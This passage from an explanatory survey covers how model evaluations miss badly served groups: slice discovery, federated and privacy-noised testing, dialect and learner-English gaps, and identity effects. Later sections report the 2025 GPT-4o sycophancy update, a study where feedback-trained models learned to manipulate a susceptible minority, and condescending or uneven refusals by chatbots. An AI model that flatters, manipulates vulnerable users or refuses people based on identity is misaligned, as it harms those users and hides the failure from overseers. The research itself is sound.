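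The lack of confirmed patterns is weak evidence that none exist, because the samples had only 115 to 160 questions. In simulations of that size, JANUS confirmed a true gap of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The gap had to be 36 to 47 points for JANUS to confirm it about 80% of the time. The decoys weren't essential, because the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, followed by the same check on held-out data, confirmed the same patterns and gave fewer false reports. When the LongBench v2 set-up contained no real patterns, JANUS reported at least one 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Without the held-out check, JANUS would have done so 23% of the time.

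Confirming a moderate gap takes much more data, especially for a small group. Suppose a model's error rate is 55% in one group and 40% elsewhere. A single test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting this gap with about 340 held-out cases if the group makes up half of them. If the group makes up a twentieth, the same chance of detection takes about 1,800 cases.

Li and colleagues' method includes a held-out check, because it uses one part of the data to pick out the badly served cases and the other to measure their loss. Clusters and tags can also be checked on held-out data, as long as there is a fixed rule for deciding whether a new case belongs. An arbitrary list of errors has an error rate of 100%, but this can't be tested on new data because there is no rule for deciding which new cases belong on the list.

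Researchers therefore also measure whether the cases in a slice belong together. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) scores how closely a slice's members lie together, which doesn't require knowing the true slices. On a benchmark of 886 problems, its search method recovered known slices more precisely than competing methods did, including slices involving rare kinds of image, misleading correlations and wrong labels. Konforti and colleagues rank their groups by compactness and by whether the model makes the same mistake throughout, and they mark down very small groups.

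Such scores help an evaluator decide which groups to examine first, but they can't replace the test on new cases. Similar images may form a tight cluster on which the model does no worse than usual. But a faulty scanner may cause errors in images that have little else in common, and a search that favours compact groups could miss them.

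## How can clients be tested when their data cannot be shared?

Most methods for finding failing slices need all the test cases in one place. Privacy law often prevents hospitals from sharing theirs, and few phone users would want to send their messages to a company's server. *Federated evaluation* sends the model to the data and returns only the scores.

### One round of federated evaluation

A test takes four steps:

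1. The server sends each client the model and the code that calculates the score.
2. Each client runs the model on its own labelled examples.
3. The client returns its mean loss, usually with the number of examples.
4. The server collects the losses and builds their distribution.

The server can use these losses to calculate the client-averaged score, any percentile and the tail average. If it also knows how many examples each client has, it can calculate the pooled score. In Najafi and colleagues' formal version, each client accepts only a limited number of such queries.

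Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, point out that scores generally reveal far less than the model updates that clients return in federated training. But scores still reveal something. If a client has only one example, its loss shows whether the model got that example right.

In *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists*, Denissen, Laton and colleagues (2026) trained a model across hospitals in Brussels, Greifswald and Prague to predict from brain scans how people with multiple sclerosis will score on a 90-second test of mental speed. The mean error was 9.19 points overall but 10.71 in Brussels, which supplied only 96 of the 3,276 scans. The Brussels patients' scores had a standard deviation of 11.6 points. If those scores roughly follow a bell curve, guessing the local average for everyone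 would give a mean error of about 9.3 points, so the model may be no use there. The Brussels test set had only about 20 scans, too few to be sure, but nobody could have spotted the possible problem from the overall error alone.

### When the server receives only a sum

Some systems hide each client's loss from the server. In *secure aggregation*, pairs of clients agree on secret random numbers, which one client adds to its result and the other subtracts. Each result then looks random to the server, but the secret numbers cancel when it adds up all the results. Paulik, Seigel and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization*, note that the resources one such protocol needs grow with the square of the number of devices, which limits a group to hundreds of devices. A server can still add up the totals from many groups.

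A sum of scores gives only the average. Models A and B from the earlier example both average 90% across 100 clients, so their sums are identical, even though B is right only 9% of the time for ten of them.

Clients can get around this by sending several numbers for the server to sum. If each also sends the square of its score and an estimate of its sampling variance, the server can calculate the spread between clients and subtract the sampling noise. To recover percentiles, the clients agree on ranges of accuracy, and each sends a list with a 1 for the range that contains its score and a 0 for every other range. The sum of the lists is a histogram. If range *j* runs from $b_{j-1}$ to $b_j$, its count is

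$$H_j=\sum_{c=1}^{K}\mathbf 1\left[b_{j-1}\le a_c<b_j\right]$$

With ranges ten points wide, B's histogram has 10 clients in the lowest range and 90 in the highest. This shows that the 5th percentile is below 10%, but not that it is 9%. If each client sends a second list with its actual score in place of the 1, the server can calculate the mean score within each range. For B's lowest range this is 9%, which is also the tail average for the worst tenth of clients.

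### Why privacy noise hits the tail hardest

Exact totals can still reveal a client's data. If the server has one histogram of 100 clients and another of 99 of them, subtracting one from the other reveals the missing client's range. *Differential privacy* limits such leaks by adding random noise to the published results. With a privacy budget of ε, a change in one client's data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

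*On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning* (Kuo, Thaker and colleagues, 2022) adds noise to average accuracies from a Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero. The noise has scale Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one client can change the result. The same method works for histograms. If one client's score moves to another range, one count falls by 1 and another rises by 1, so Δ is 2. With ε = 1, the noise on each count has a scale of 2 and a standard deviation of $2\sqrt2$, or about 2.8 clients.

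Suppose 1,000 clients have these results:

| Accuracy | Clients | Noise as a share of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 5 | 57% |
| 50–60% | 15 | 19% |
| 60–70% | 40 | 7% |
| 70–80% | 120 | 2% |
| 80–90% | 330 | 0.9% |
| 90–100% | 490 | 0.6% |

The noise is equally large in every range, so it barely affects the count of 490 but can exceed the count of 5. If a second model had no clients below 50%, there would still be a 9% chance that its noisy count in that range was higher than the first model's. Noise on the mean accuracy would have a standard deviation of only 0.14 percentage points, so an evaluator who looked only at the mean would think that protecting privacy had almost no effect on the results.

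Repeated tests make this worse because they share one privacy budget. Under the simplest accounting, testing ten models multiplies the noise by ten, raising its standard deviation from 2.8 clients to 28, which is more than the 20 clients below 60%. Testing more clients helps because the noise stays the same size while the counts grow. With 100,000 clients and the same distribution, 500 would be below 50%, and noise of 2.8 would hardly matter. But among 30 hospitals, the noise would hide a single failing hospital.

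An evaluator can also reduce the noise by publishing less. If the only published result is the number of clients below 60%, one client can change it by at most 1, so the noise falls to 1.4 on a count of 20. Better methods may reduce the noise further. But differential privacy is designed to hide what any one client contributed, so it will always be hard to see under it that a model fails a particular client.

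### Clients that never answer

Some clients are offline, too slow or unwilling to take part. Suppose a model is 95% accurate for four-fifths of clients, half of whom respond, and 70% accurate for the remaining fifth, of whom one in ten responds. The true client-averaged score is 90%, but the average among clients that respond is 93.8%. The badly served fifth makes up only 4.8% of the responses. If $\pi_c$ is the probability that client *c* responds and $\bar\pi$ its mean, the expected error is approximately

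$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\pi_c,a_c)}{\bar\pi}$$

The bias from clients not responding has the same form as the gap between pooled and client-averaged scores, with each client's chance of responding in place of its number of items. Inviting more clients doesn't reduce this bias. The evaluator can give more weight to kinds of client that rarely respond, but only if some of them respond and the evaluator knows which kind they are.

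In the Apple system that Paulik and colleagues describe, a device takes part only if its owner has opted in and the device is idle, charging and on an unmetered network. They acknowledge that these conditions could bias the results. People who rely on mobile data, for instance, would rarely be included. Before a full release, Apple's teams commonly compare two versions of a feature in live experiments, which can reveal some of this bias.

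### Choosing a model from noisy scores

Kuo and colleagues measured how much missing clients and privacy noise matter when a developer uses federated evaluation to choose training settings, such as how fast a model learns. They used four datasets, each with between 100 and about 10,000 evaluation clients, and trained models with 128 random combinations of settings on each dataset. They then repeatedly drew 16 of the combinations and picked the one that scored best on a sample of clients.

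Choosing a model by testing on very few clients raised the chosen model's median error rate by up to 8% on CIFAR-10 and up to 2% on the other datasets, compared with testing on every client. Without privacy noise, testing on about 100 clients was enough to avoid most of this increase.

Biased participation could do much more damage. When the researchers made clients with high accuracy more likely to respond, the chosen CIFAR-10 model's error rate reached 90% with small samples, as bad as random guessing among ten categories. Some settings produced models that made no errors for a few clients but did badly overall, and those models scored well on the biased samples.

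With privacy noise at ε = 1 and fewer than 1% of clients, the chosen settings were about as good as random ones on all four datasets. At ε = 0.1, the method often failed on CIFAR-10 even with all 100 clients, and the other datasets required at least 30% of clients. Sophisticated tuning methods, which discard weak candidates early based on rough scores, were affected most. On each dataset, the method that was best without noise became the worst with 1% of clients and a generous privacy budget of ε = 100.

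Kuo and colleagues counted every client equally whenever they added privacy noise. In a pooled score, a client with a lot of data could change the result more, so hiding its contribution would take more noise. Their most practical remedy was to choose the settings on similar public data, which need no privacy noise, though choosing them on poorly matched data could be worse than choosing at random.

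These experiments used small models and judged them by average performance. Kuo and colleagues left the effect on the worst-served clients to future work. Najafi and colleagues have since derived guarantees for unseen clients from the losses that clients return, but such methods do not yet seem to be routine. *Multimodal medical diagnosis* (2026), a review of AI for poorly equipped hospitals, still calls for federated tests that measure variation between sites as well as overall accuracy.

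### Apple's tests on users' devices

Apple originally built its system to personalise speech recognition. Each device keeps a sample of its owner's recent interactions and periodically downloads a list of available tests. It picks one at random, checks conditions such as the device type and software version, runs the test and returns the results. The servers remove identifiers but store each device's results separately. Developers can therefore calculate any percentile, but users get less protection than under secure aggregation. Paulik and colleagues considered this acceptable because a few scores reveal much less than a model update. Users can look up what their device has shared.

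A harder problem is that devices rarely hold the right answers. For a feature that suggests apps, the right answer is the app the user opens. Speech recognition requires an accurate transcript, which the device doesn't have, and relying on users' corrections would over-represent the errors that people noticed. Apple instead estimated the word error rate from a second model's confidence in each word:

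$$\text{estimated error}=100\left(1-\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{w\in U}c(w)\right)+\rho$$

Here *U* is the list of recognised words, *c*(*w*) is the estimated probability that word *w* is right, and ρ is a fixed correction for words the recogniser left out. On 3,654 requests transcribed by people, the estimate was 12.1% and the true rate was 12.0%. On users' devices, the estimate was 14.4% with 10,000 requests and settled at about 13% with 100,000 or more. Apple traced the remaining difference to recordings without speech, which it had removed from the transcribed set.

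The estimated error rate closely matches the actual rate on average, but it can be wrong for particular groups. If the confidence model's scores are too high for a certain accent, the estimated error rate will be too low for people with that accent, and the fixed correction can't repair this. A device usually has no record of its owner's accent, so the developer can't easily check those users separately. The developer can group users by device type, but this helps only if the failures depend on the device.

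Google has used federated evaluation to check whether personalising a model harms any users. Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019) found in *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* that a significant fraction of users benefited, but stressed the need to make sure others weren't made worse off. A histogram of the change in each user's score would show how many users were made worse off, which an average gain could hide.

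### MedPerf for hospitals

MedPerf is an open platform for testing medical AI, built by a consortium of companies, universities and hospitals. A committee defines the task and supplies three software packages, which prepare the data, run a model and calculate the scores. Each hospital prepares and labels its own cases, then runs a compatibility check. Once the committee approves the dataset, the hospital downloads the models, runs them locally and reviews the results. MedPerf uploads the results only if the hospital agrees. The tumour-segmentation challenge ran on this platform.

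Letting hospitals withhold their results makes it easier for them to join, but it can bias the published results, since each hospital sees its scores before deciding whether to release them. An organiser could reduce this risk by asking hospitals to commit to release before they see their scores, or at least by publishing how many withheld them.

Model owners face a risk too, because each hospital receives a copy of the model. Karargyris and colleagues left stronger protection for models to later versions of MedPerf. Many leading commercial models can't be downloaded. MedPerf can test such a model through the provider's online service, but then the patient data leave the hospital, and their privacy depends on the provider's legal and technical safeguards.

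### What hospital projects reported in 2025 and 2026

In the tumour challenge, communicating with the hospitals was a bigger obstacle than computing. Running all 41 models on 100 patients' data took 86 hours on one graphics processor, but Zenk and colleagues spent several weeks setting up the software at the hospitals. They diagnosed faults remotely through log files, emails and video calls. Some hospitals' IT departments prohibited Docker, the packaging software that participants had used, so the organisers converted every submission to another format. They warn that changes in staff, hardware or software could make it hard to keep such a test running for years.

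The organisers also had to find labelling errors in scans they often couldn't see. Among the cases they could check, 54.4% of the major errors were in the fifth where a leading model and the expert outline agreed least. A hospital could run the same check locally and have an expert review that fifth. The expert should correct only real labelling errors, because deleting every scan with low agreement would also remove the scans the model got wrong.

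Network security also delayed projects that trained models. Schoenpflug, Bagan Benavides and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating real-world challenges*, linked three sites to analyse melanoma samples. The server needed an open port, which hospital and corporate networks treat as a security risk, so the team moved it to a commercial cloud and allowed connections only from approved addresses. Finding suitable hardware and network locations took several weeks. Some training runs took more than three weeks, partly because each round had to wait for the slowest site. A one-off evaluation avoids repeated rounds, but a slow site can still miss the deadline.

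Software can make the security review easier. In *OpenFL*, Foley, Sheller and colleagues (2022) describe a system that gives all partners the code and the list of permitted tasks in advance. The server can only request tasks on that list, so a hospital's IT staff know what might run on their machines.

Legal and organisational work can take longer than the technical setup. Karargyris and colleagues report that data agreements between hospitals often take several months. In *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth*, Peltonen and Chomutare (2026) look back on a three-year project to train language models on clinical notes at nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries. Firewall settings took weeks, and a shared code of conduct took months. Europe had no legal framework for cross-border health-data networks. The doctors, lawyers and computer scientists involved also meant different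 things by "data quality". In an evaluation, this could make two hospitals' scores incomparable.

Peltonen and Chomutare's paper is a commentary on one project they took part in, not a controlled comparison. But their warning that well-resourced institutions may come to dominate such networks applies to evaluation too. A hospital without spare staff or a suitable graphics processor is likely to drop out, and its patients may differ from those at the hospitals that remain. Peltonen and Chomutare propose letting such partners contribute what they can, with help from better-equipped ones. For an evaluation, that could mean lending a small hospital a preconfigured computer and a technician, so that it only has to supply and label its cases.

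## Which users do language models serve worse than their test scores suggest?

Companies that run chatbots usually keep their users' conversations on their own servers, but they seldom know a user's dialect, schooling or first language. Most of the widely used tests are in standard American English. To find out how a model does for people who write differently, researchers can rewrite the test questions as those people might have typed them, or they can recruit real people, which takes more time and money.

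### Dialects of English

In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), Pan, Choi and colleagues used a program that applies grammatical rules to rewrite three sets of test questions in six varieties of English. One rule drops forms of "to be", so "She is always studying" becomes "She always studying". They tested Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B, both small models, and GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models at the time.

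Their headline result is a fall in accuracy of up to 20%. It counts only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, so it leaves out any gains on other questions. On MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge, Gemma 2B got 34.1% right in both standard and Singaporean English. In Singaporean English it missed 21.6% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, or about 7 points, but got as many others right. Guessing among MMLU's four options would give 25%, so many of Gemma's correct answers were probably luck, and any rewording might have changed which questions it got right.

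The yes-or-no questions in BoolQ allow a cleaner comparison, because for some dialects the program changed nearly all of them.

| Change in accuracy on BoolQ, in points | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | −3.6 | −2.8 | −1.9 |
| Indian English | −3.2 | −4.2 | −2.3 |
| Singaporean English | −4.8 | −5.6 | −3.1 |

GPT-4o-mini loses at most 3.3 points on MMLU in Chicano English. Its apparent loss of 6.1 points, the largest for any dialect, is the difference between its accuracy on the whole set of 11,672 questions and its accuracy on the 6,772 that the program changed. On the changed questions, the model was right 65.4% of the time in Chicano English and kept 95.2% of its correct answers from standard English. Its accuracy on the same questions in standard English was therefore at most 65.4 / 0.952, or 68.7%, which is 3.3 points higher.

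Pan and colleagues found that a few constructions caused much of the lost accuracy, and identified three: dropping "to be", writing "y'all", and using "it" where standard English has "there". Each accounted for at least 45% of the accuracy lost in the dialect on the questions where it applied. A developer could therefore recover a good deal of accuracy in several dialects by training on a few rules.

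### Non-native English

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Trans-EnV*, used language models to do the rewriting. One model applied linguistic features one at a time, such as leaving out a preposition, and another checked that the meaning had not changed. The researchers produced 18 dialects and 20 kinds of learner English, one basic and one intermediate for each of ten first languages, and ran seven models on six rewritten tests. In the dialects, average accuracy fell by 1.3% on knowledge tests and 4.7% on reasoning tests. In learner English, it fell by 10.9% and 22.6% respectively.

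The learner results are less alarming than they look because the rewriting probably spoiled many of the questions. WinoGrande, a reasoning test, offers two options per question, so guessing gives 50%. When the questions were rewritten in basic learner English, all seven models scored below 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 91.1% to 44.6%. The largest drop that Lee and colleagues report, 46.3%, comes from this test.

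Scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, also suggest that about a fifth of the problems lost information or acquired a different answer when they were rewritten in basic learner English. Six of the seven models scored between 74.9% and 76.7% on the rewritten problems, although their original scores had ranged from 91.1% to 96.4%. If the models had differed in how well they understood learners, their scores would have varied more. When people checked 200 rewritten sentences that the checking model had accepted, they judged that about one in six no longer meant the same as the original.

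The dialect results are more believable, at least outside WinoGrande. On ARC, a test of school science, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.5% in standard English and averaged 96.8% across the dialects.

Test questions also differ from what people usually ask chatbots for, which is often help with writing. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) started with requests that Chinese speakers had sent to chatbots, such as for a summary or a letter. They had a model translate each request into English at several levels of skill, producing a dataset of 190,911 versions called FABLE. They then gave the same 5,000 versions to 34 *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, and had another model grade the responses on a five-point scale.

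The requests were rated from 1 to 4 on several aspects of fluency, including content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and spelling and punctuation. Each additional point on an aspect was associated with a response that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. Responses from a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher. If the relationship is linear, raising a request's rating from 1 to 4 on the most influential aspect would add about 0.42 points to the response's score, as much as using a model a hundred times as large.

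The models rarely copied users' spelling mistakes. But when a request was poorly organised or used a limited vocabulary, the response tended to be weaker in the same way. Someone who asks for help with an email because their English is poor may therefore get a worse email than a fluent writer would.

Part of this effect may have little to do with fluency. The rating for content covers how fully the writer develops an idea, so a low rating can mean that the request contained less information. A human assistant would also do worse with less information. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, better organisation made almost no difference, and better grammar was associated with slightly worse responses. The grades agreed only moderately with those of human readers (a correlation of 0.55).

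None of these three studies used English text written by dialect speakers or learners. Rewriting can exaggerate a gap by damaging the questions, but it can also understate one. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which texts written by African American English speakers lowered performance more than texts from the rule-based program did.

### Users who state their identity

A model may also respond differently depending on what users reveal about themselves. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B by putting a short user biography before each multiple-choice question. Some biographies described a highly educated native speaker of English, others a person with little schooling or weak English.

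On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude and Llama were all significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when they were given no user biography. On a set of 1,000 science questions, the differences were smaller, and GPT-4's were not significant. Country mattered less when the user was well educated. Among these users, Claude did worse for those from Iran, while GPT-4 and Llama showed essentially no differences between the United States, Iran and China.

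Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no biography. GPT-4 hardly ever refused, and Llama refused about 2% of the time in both cases. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 44% of those Claude gave to less educated users.

Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies, many of them written by a language model, may be caricatures. All three models are also long out of date. But the design is less artificial now that chatbots remember facts from earlier conversations. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Adding an irrelevant user profile lowered accuracy on standard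 tests by up to 4.3%. This drop comes from having any profile at all, and doesn't show that accuracy falls more for one group of users than another.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tried to separate the effects of stated identity from those of dialect. They asked two open-weight models to respond in one sentence to each of about 2,200 sentence openings from Wikipedia, on gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts introduced the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Others had no introduction, but gave the instruction in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), Singaporean English or standard English. One model, Gemma 3 12B, had a refusal rate 7.5 points higher when the user was introduced as Black than when he was introduced as White. The other, Qwen3-VL-8B, never refused.

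Gemma seems often to have refused because it treated the prompt's unfinished sentence as an incomplete request, which has little to do with safety. Of its 1,743 refusals, 1,705 were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt, and only 38 were outright refusals. There were 630 evasions when the user was introduced as "Black", 116 in AAVE, 95 in standard English with no introduction, and 16 in Singaporean English. Haq and Saldías conclude that a stated identity activates safety filters and that dialect bypasses them, but AAVE produced slightly more evasions than standard English, and most of the drop from 630 to 116 came from leaving out the introduction. Incomplete requests don't explain the gap between "Black" and "White", since those prompts differed by a single word.

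A name reveals less about a user than a biography does, and its effect appears to be small. For *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), OpenAI researchers tested their company's own product, ChatGPT, by comparing its responses to the same requests from users with different names. They found no difference in overall quality between names that suggest different genders or ethnic groups, and less than 1% of the differences in responses reflected a harmful stereotype. Such stereotypes were more common in open-ended tasks such as writing a story, so the average over all requests understates the problem for people who mostly ask for stories.

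### Real customers and simulated ones

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people to play customers of an online shop in *Lost in Simulation*. Each person received four tasks, such as returning an order, and tried to complete them by chatting with GPT-4o, which could look up and change records in the shop's database. A task counted as a success only if the database ended up in exactly the right state and the customer had received all the necessary information.

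| Successful tasks, US participants | Standard American English | AAVE |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| Aged 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| Aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% |

The overall gap of 11 points remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty (p < 0.001). The gap was widest among the oldest participants, but only 22 AAVE speakers were 55 or over. They had about 88 conversations, so their success rate is uncertain by at least 10 points either way. This is too imprecise to show that older AAVE speakers do worse than younger ones, although the difference between the two dialects in that age group is well supported (p = 0.001). Young participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria succeeded in 44% to 46% of tasks, with no significant differences between countries.

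Developers normally run this test with a language model playing the customer. Seshadri and colleagues first ran it that way five times, then picked three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100%, so the simulated customers averaged 50% on the chosen tasks by design. That is almost exactly the success rate for speakers of standard American English, but more than 10 points too high for AAVE speakers. A developer who tested only with simulated customers would have no sign that the estimate was wrong for AAVE speakers.

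American participants also succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks at which the simulated customers had always failed. Part of this mismatch is sampling noise, because a task with a true success rate of 30% has a 17% chance of producing five failures in a row. But both dialect groups drew from the same tasks, so the choice of tasks can't explain the gap between the groups.

The simulated score also depends on which model plays the customer. Across all 115 shop tasks, GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% with four different simulators. Simulated customers used polite phrases in 39% of their messages, about twice as often as real people.

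The experiment could not separate the effect of dialect from that of race, because the researchers recruited White speakers of standard American English and Black speakers of AAVE. Some of the dialect gap may also not be the model's fault. In a sample of 45 failed conversations with real people, the researchers attributed 62% to the user alone and 24% to the agent alone, whereas the agent was the more common cause with simulated users. Some participants may have misread their instructions or left out a request.

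Language models that simulate people can appear to represent everyone equally well when an evaluator checks only the usual categories, such as gender and age. The models in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) imitated individual survey respondents with about equal accuracy for men and women and across age groups, but most of their errors concerned people who gave uncommon answers.

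### Languages and countries

Most of the dialect and identity results come from small or outdated models, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with real customers on a leading model of 2026. Evidence on language and country is more recent. For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from school, university and professional exams in 86 countries, and tested models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

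The questions fall into groups by how much the answer depends on place. An answer about the laws of physics is the same everywhere, while an answer about a speed limit varies by country. Other questions concern a fact about one region, which may appear in major English reference works or mainly in local sources. The scores below weight every language equally.

| Accuracy in the original language | Same everywhere | Varies by country | Regional, well documented | Regional, mainly local sources | All questions |
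|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% | 77.7% | 86.4% | 75.2% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 76.2% | 86.1% | 72.5% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 83.3% | 67.0% | 74.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 70.9% | 66.5% | 80.0% | 57.0% | 67.3% |

Each model scored 11 to 23 points lower on local facts than on well-documented ones. Some drop is expected because the local facts are scarce in English sources, but this one is large enough that the overall score overstates accuracy by 4 to 10 points for users who ask about local history or customs.

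The gaps are also concentrated in certain countries. For 13.6% of the regional questions, the tested models as a group did no better than chance in either the original language or English. In a few countries the share was above 30%, and among countries with many questions it was highest in Ghana and Nigeria. Some of these questions may be obscure or badly worded, so the share is an upper limit on how many the models should have known but didn't.

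Switching to English does not help users of the leading models. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 79.7% on questions in the original languages and 71.2% on English translations. GPT-5.5 produced the translations and people did not check all of them, so translation errors may explain part of the difference. Most open-weight models scored higher on the English translations.

A score for one language can hide differences between countries. On regional questions from Spanish-speaking countries, asking in Spanish instead of English helped more than average for Costa Rica, Cuba and Bolivia, and less than average for Panama and Uruguay. The best model can also vary by language. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest overall score, but another model beat it in 36 of the 91 languages. Only eight of those leads were statistically significant, so most of the 36 may be due to chance.

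For technical subjects in a widely spoken language, the gap can be small. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) compared four models on 433 questions in electrical and computer engineering, each in Persian and in English. The advantage of English ranged from −0.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 2.5 points for Grok 4, with no significant difference overall. The models answered many questions correctly in only one of the two languages, but these differences nearly cancelled out in the totals, much as they did for Gemma 2B in Singaporean English. The data can't rule out an English advantage of up to 6 points for Grok.

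Translation shows a similar pattern. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), models translated texts through a sequence of languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91.0 points for languages with abundant training data and 89.9 for those with a moderate amount.

A correct answer is less useful to someone who can't easily read it. In *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated bilingual users whose earlier messages showed how well they knew their second language. Two small open-weight models mostly replied in the main language of the latest question, regardless of the user's proficiency. When English speakers with limited Korean asked a question mostly in Korean, one model replied mainly in English, as the researchers considered suitable, 2% of the time. Real bilinguals only partly share the researchers' criteria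 for suitability. When 25 Korean–English speakers picked suitable responses for various users, 71% of their choices met those criteria.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

The badly served users discussed so far belonged to groups that a researcher could define in advance. A model can also fail a small number of people who share no dialect or country. In late April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, or too agreeable. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

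Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which ran the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April, four days after the release started.

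The cause probably lay in training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users' preference for agreeable answers would also have made the user trial less informative, because someone whose unfounded fears a chatbot confirms may well give it a thumbs-up. Breaking down the approval ratings by user would not have solved this, because the people most at risk could have been among the most satisfied.

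OpenAI gave no figures for how many people the update harmed, so it is unclear how concentrated the harm was.

### Training on feedback from a susceptible minority

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) shows how training could confine bad behaviour to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small open-weight models to get good ratings from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-like conversations. Some users rewarded harmful responses, such as encouragement of a self-destructive habit. Even when only 2% of users did this, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

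The average reward, like a pooled score, weights each group by its size, so a model that had to treat all users the same would lose more reward from the 98% than it gained from the 2%. But a language model can adapt to what each user writes. If that writing shows which users are susceptible, the model can earn more reward from them without losing any from the others, and the average rises however small the minority is. A smaller minority only weakens the incentive and slows the learning.

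Tests on ordinary users would not reveal the manipulation, since the model treats them well. Williams and colleagues also tried extra safety training and using another model to filter out bad responses, which helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the users were simulated and some were susceptible by design, the experiment shows that feedback training can cause this manipulation, not that it did so in ChatGPT.

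### Small shares of a very large number

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. A failure that affects 0.1% of them would affect 1.2 million people, yet a test on 1,000 randomly chosen users would have a 37% chance of including none of the affected users.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The estimates don't measure how well ChatGPT responded to these people.

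A user trial is a poor way to check how a model treats people who discuss suicidal plans. A trial with 10,000 users would include about 15 who did so in a given week. If the new version turned all 15 from satisfied to dissatisfied, overall approval would fall by 0.15 points. That is less than the standard deviation from sampling noise alone, which is 0.4 points at an approval rate of 80%.

Unlike speakers of a dialect, these users can be recognised by what they talk about, so a developer can write tests for them directly. OpenAI did this with more than 170 mental-health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update cut the share of responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of acceptable responses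 on the test prompts rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and from 77% to 91% for suicide.

OpenAI set the standards and ran the tests itself. It also built the tests around cases that its earlier models had handled badly, and the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Multiplying 1.2 million by the 9% of responses that were still unacceptable would therefore not give the number of suicidal users who receive a bad answer.

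## Can one ranking of language models hold for users who differ?

Some users get worse responses than others from the same model. Even when all the responses are competent, users can also disagree about which model is best, because one wants brevity and another wants detail. Public leaderboards average over these differences in taste. The best known is Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site combines everyone's votes into one ranking.

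### From votes to a ranking

The usual method is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates back to 1929 and which, according to *AutoEval Done Right* (2024), chess and Go federations also use to rank players. It gives each language model *i* a strength $\beta_i$ and assumes that the chance of winning a vote depends only on the difference in strength:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

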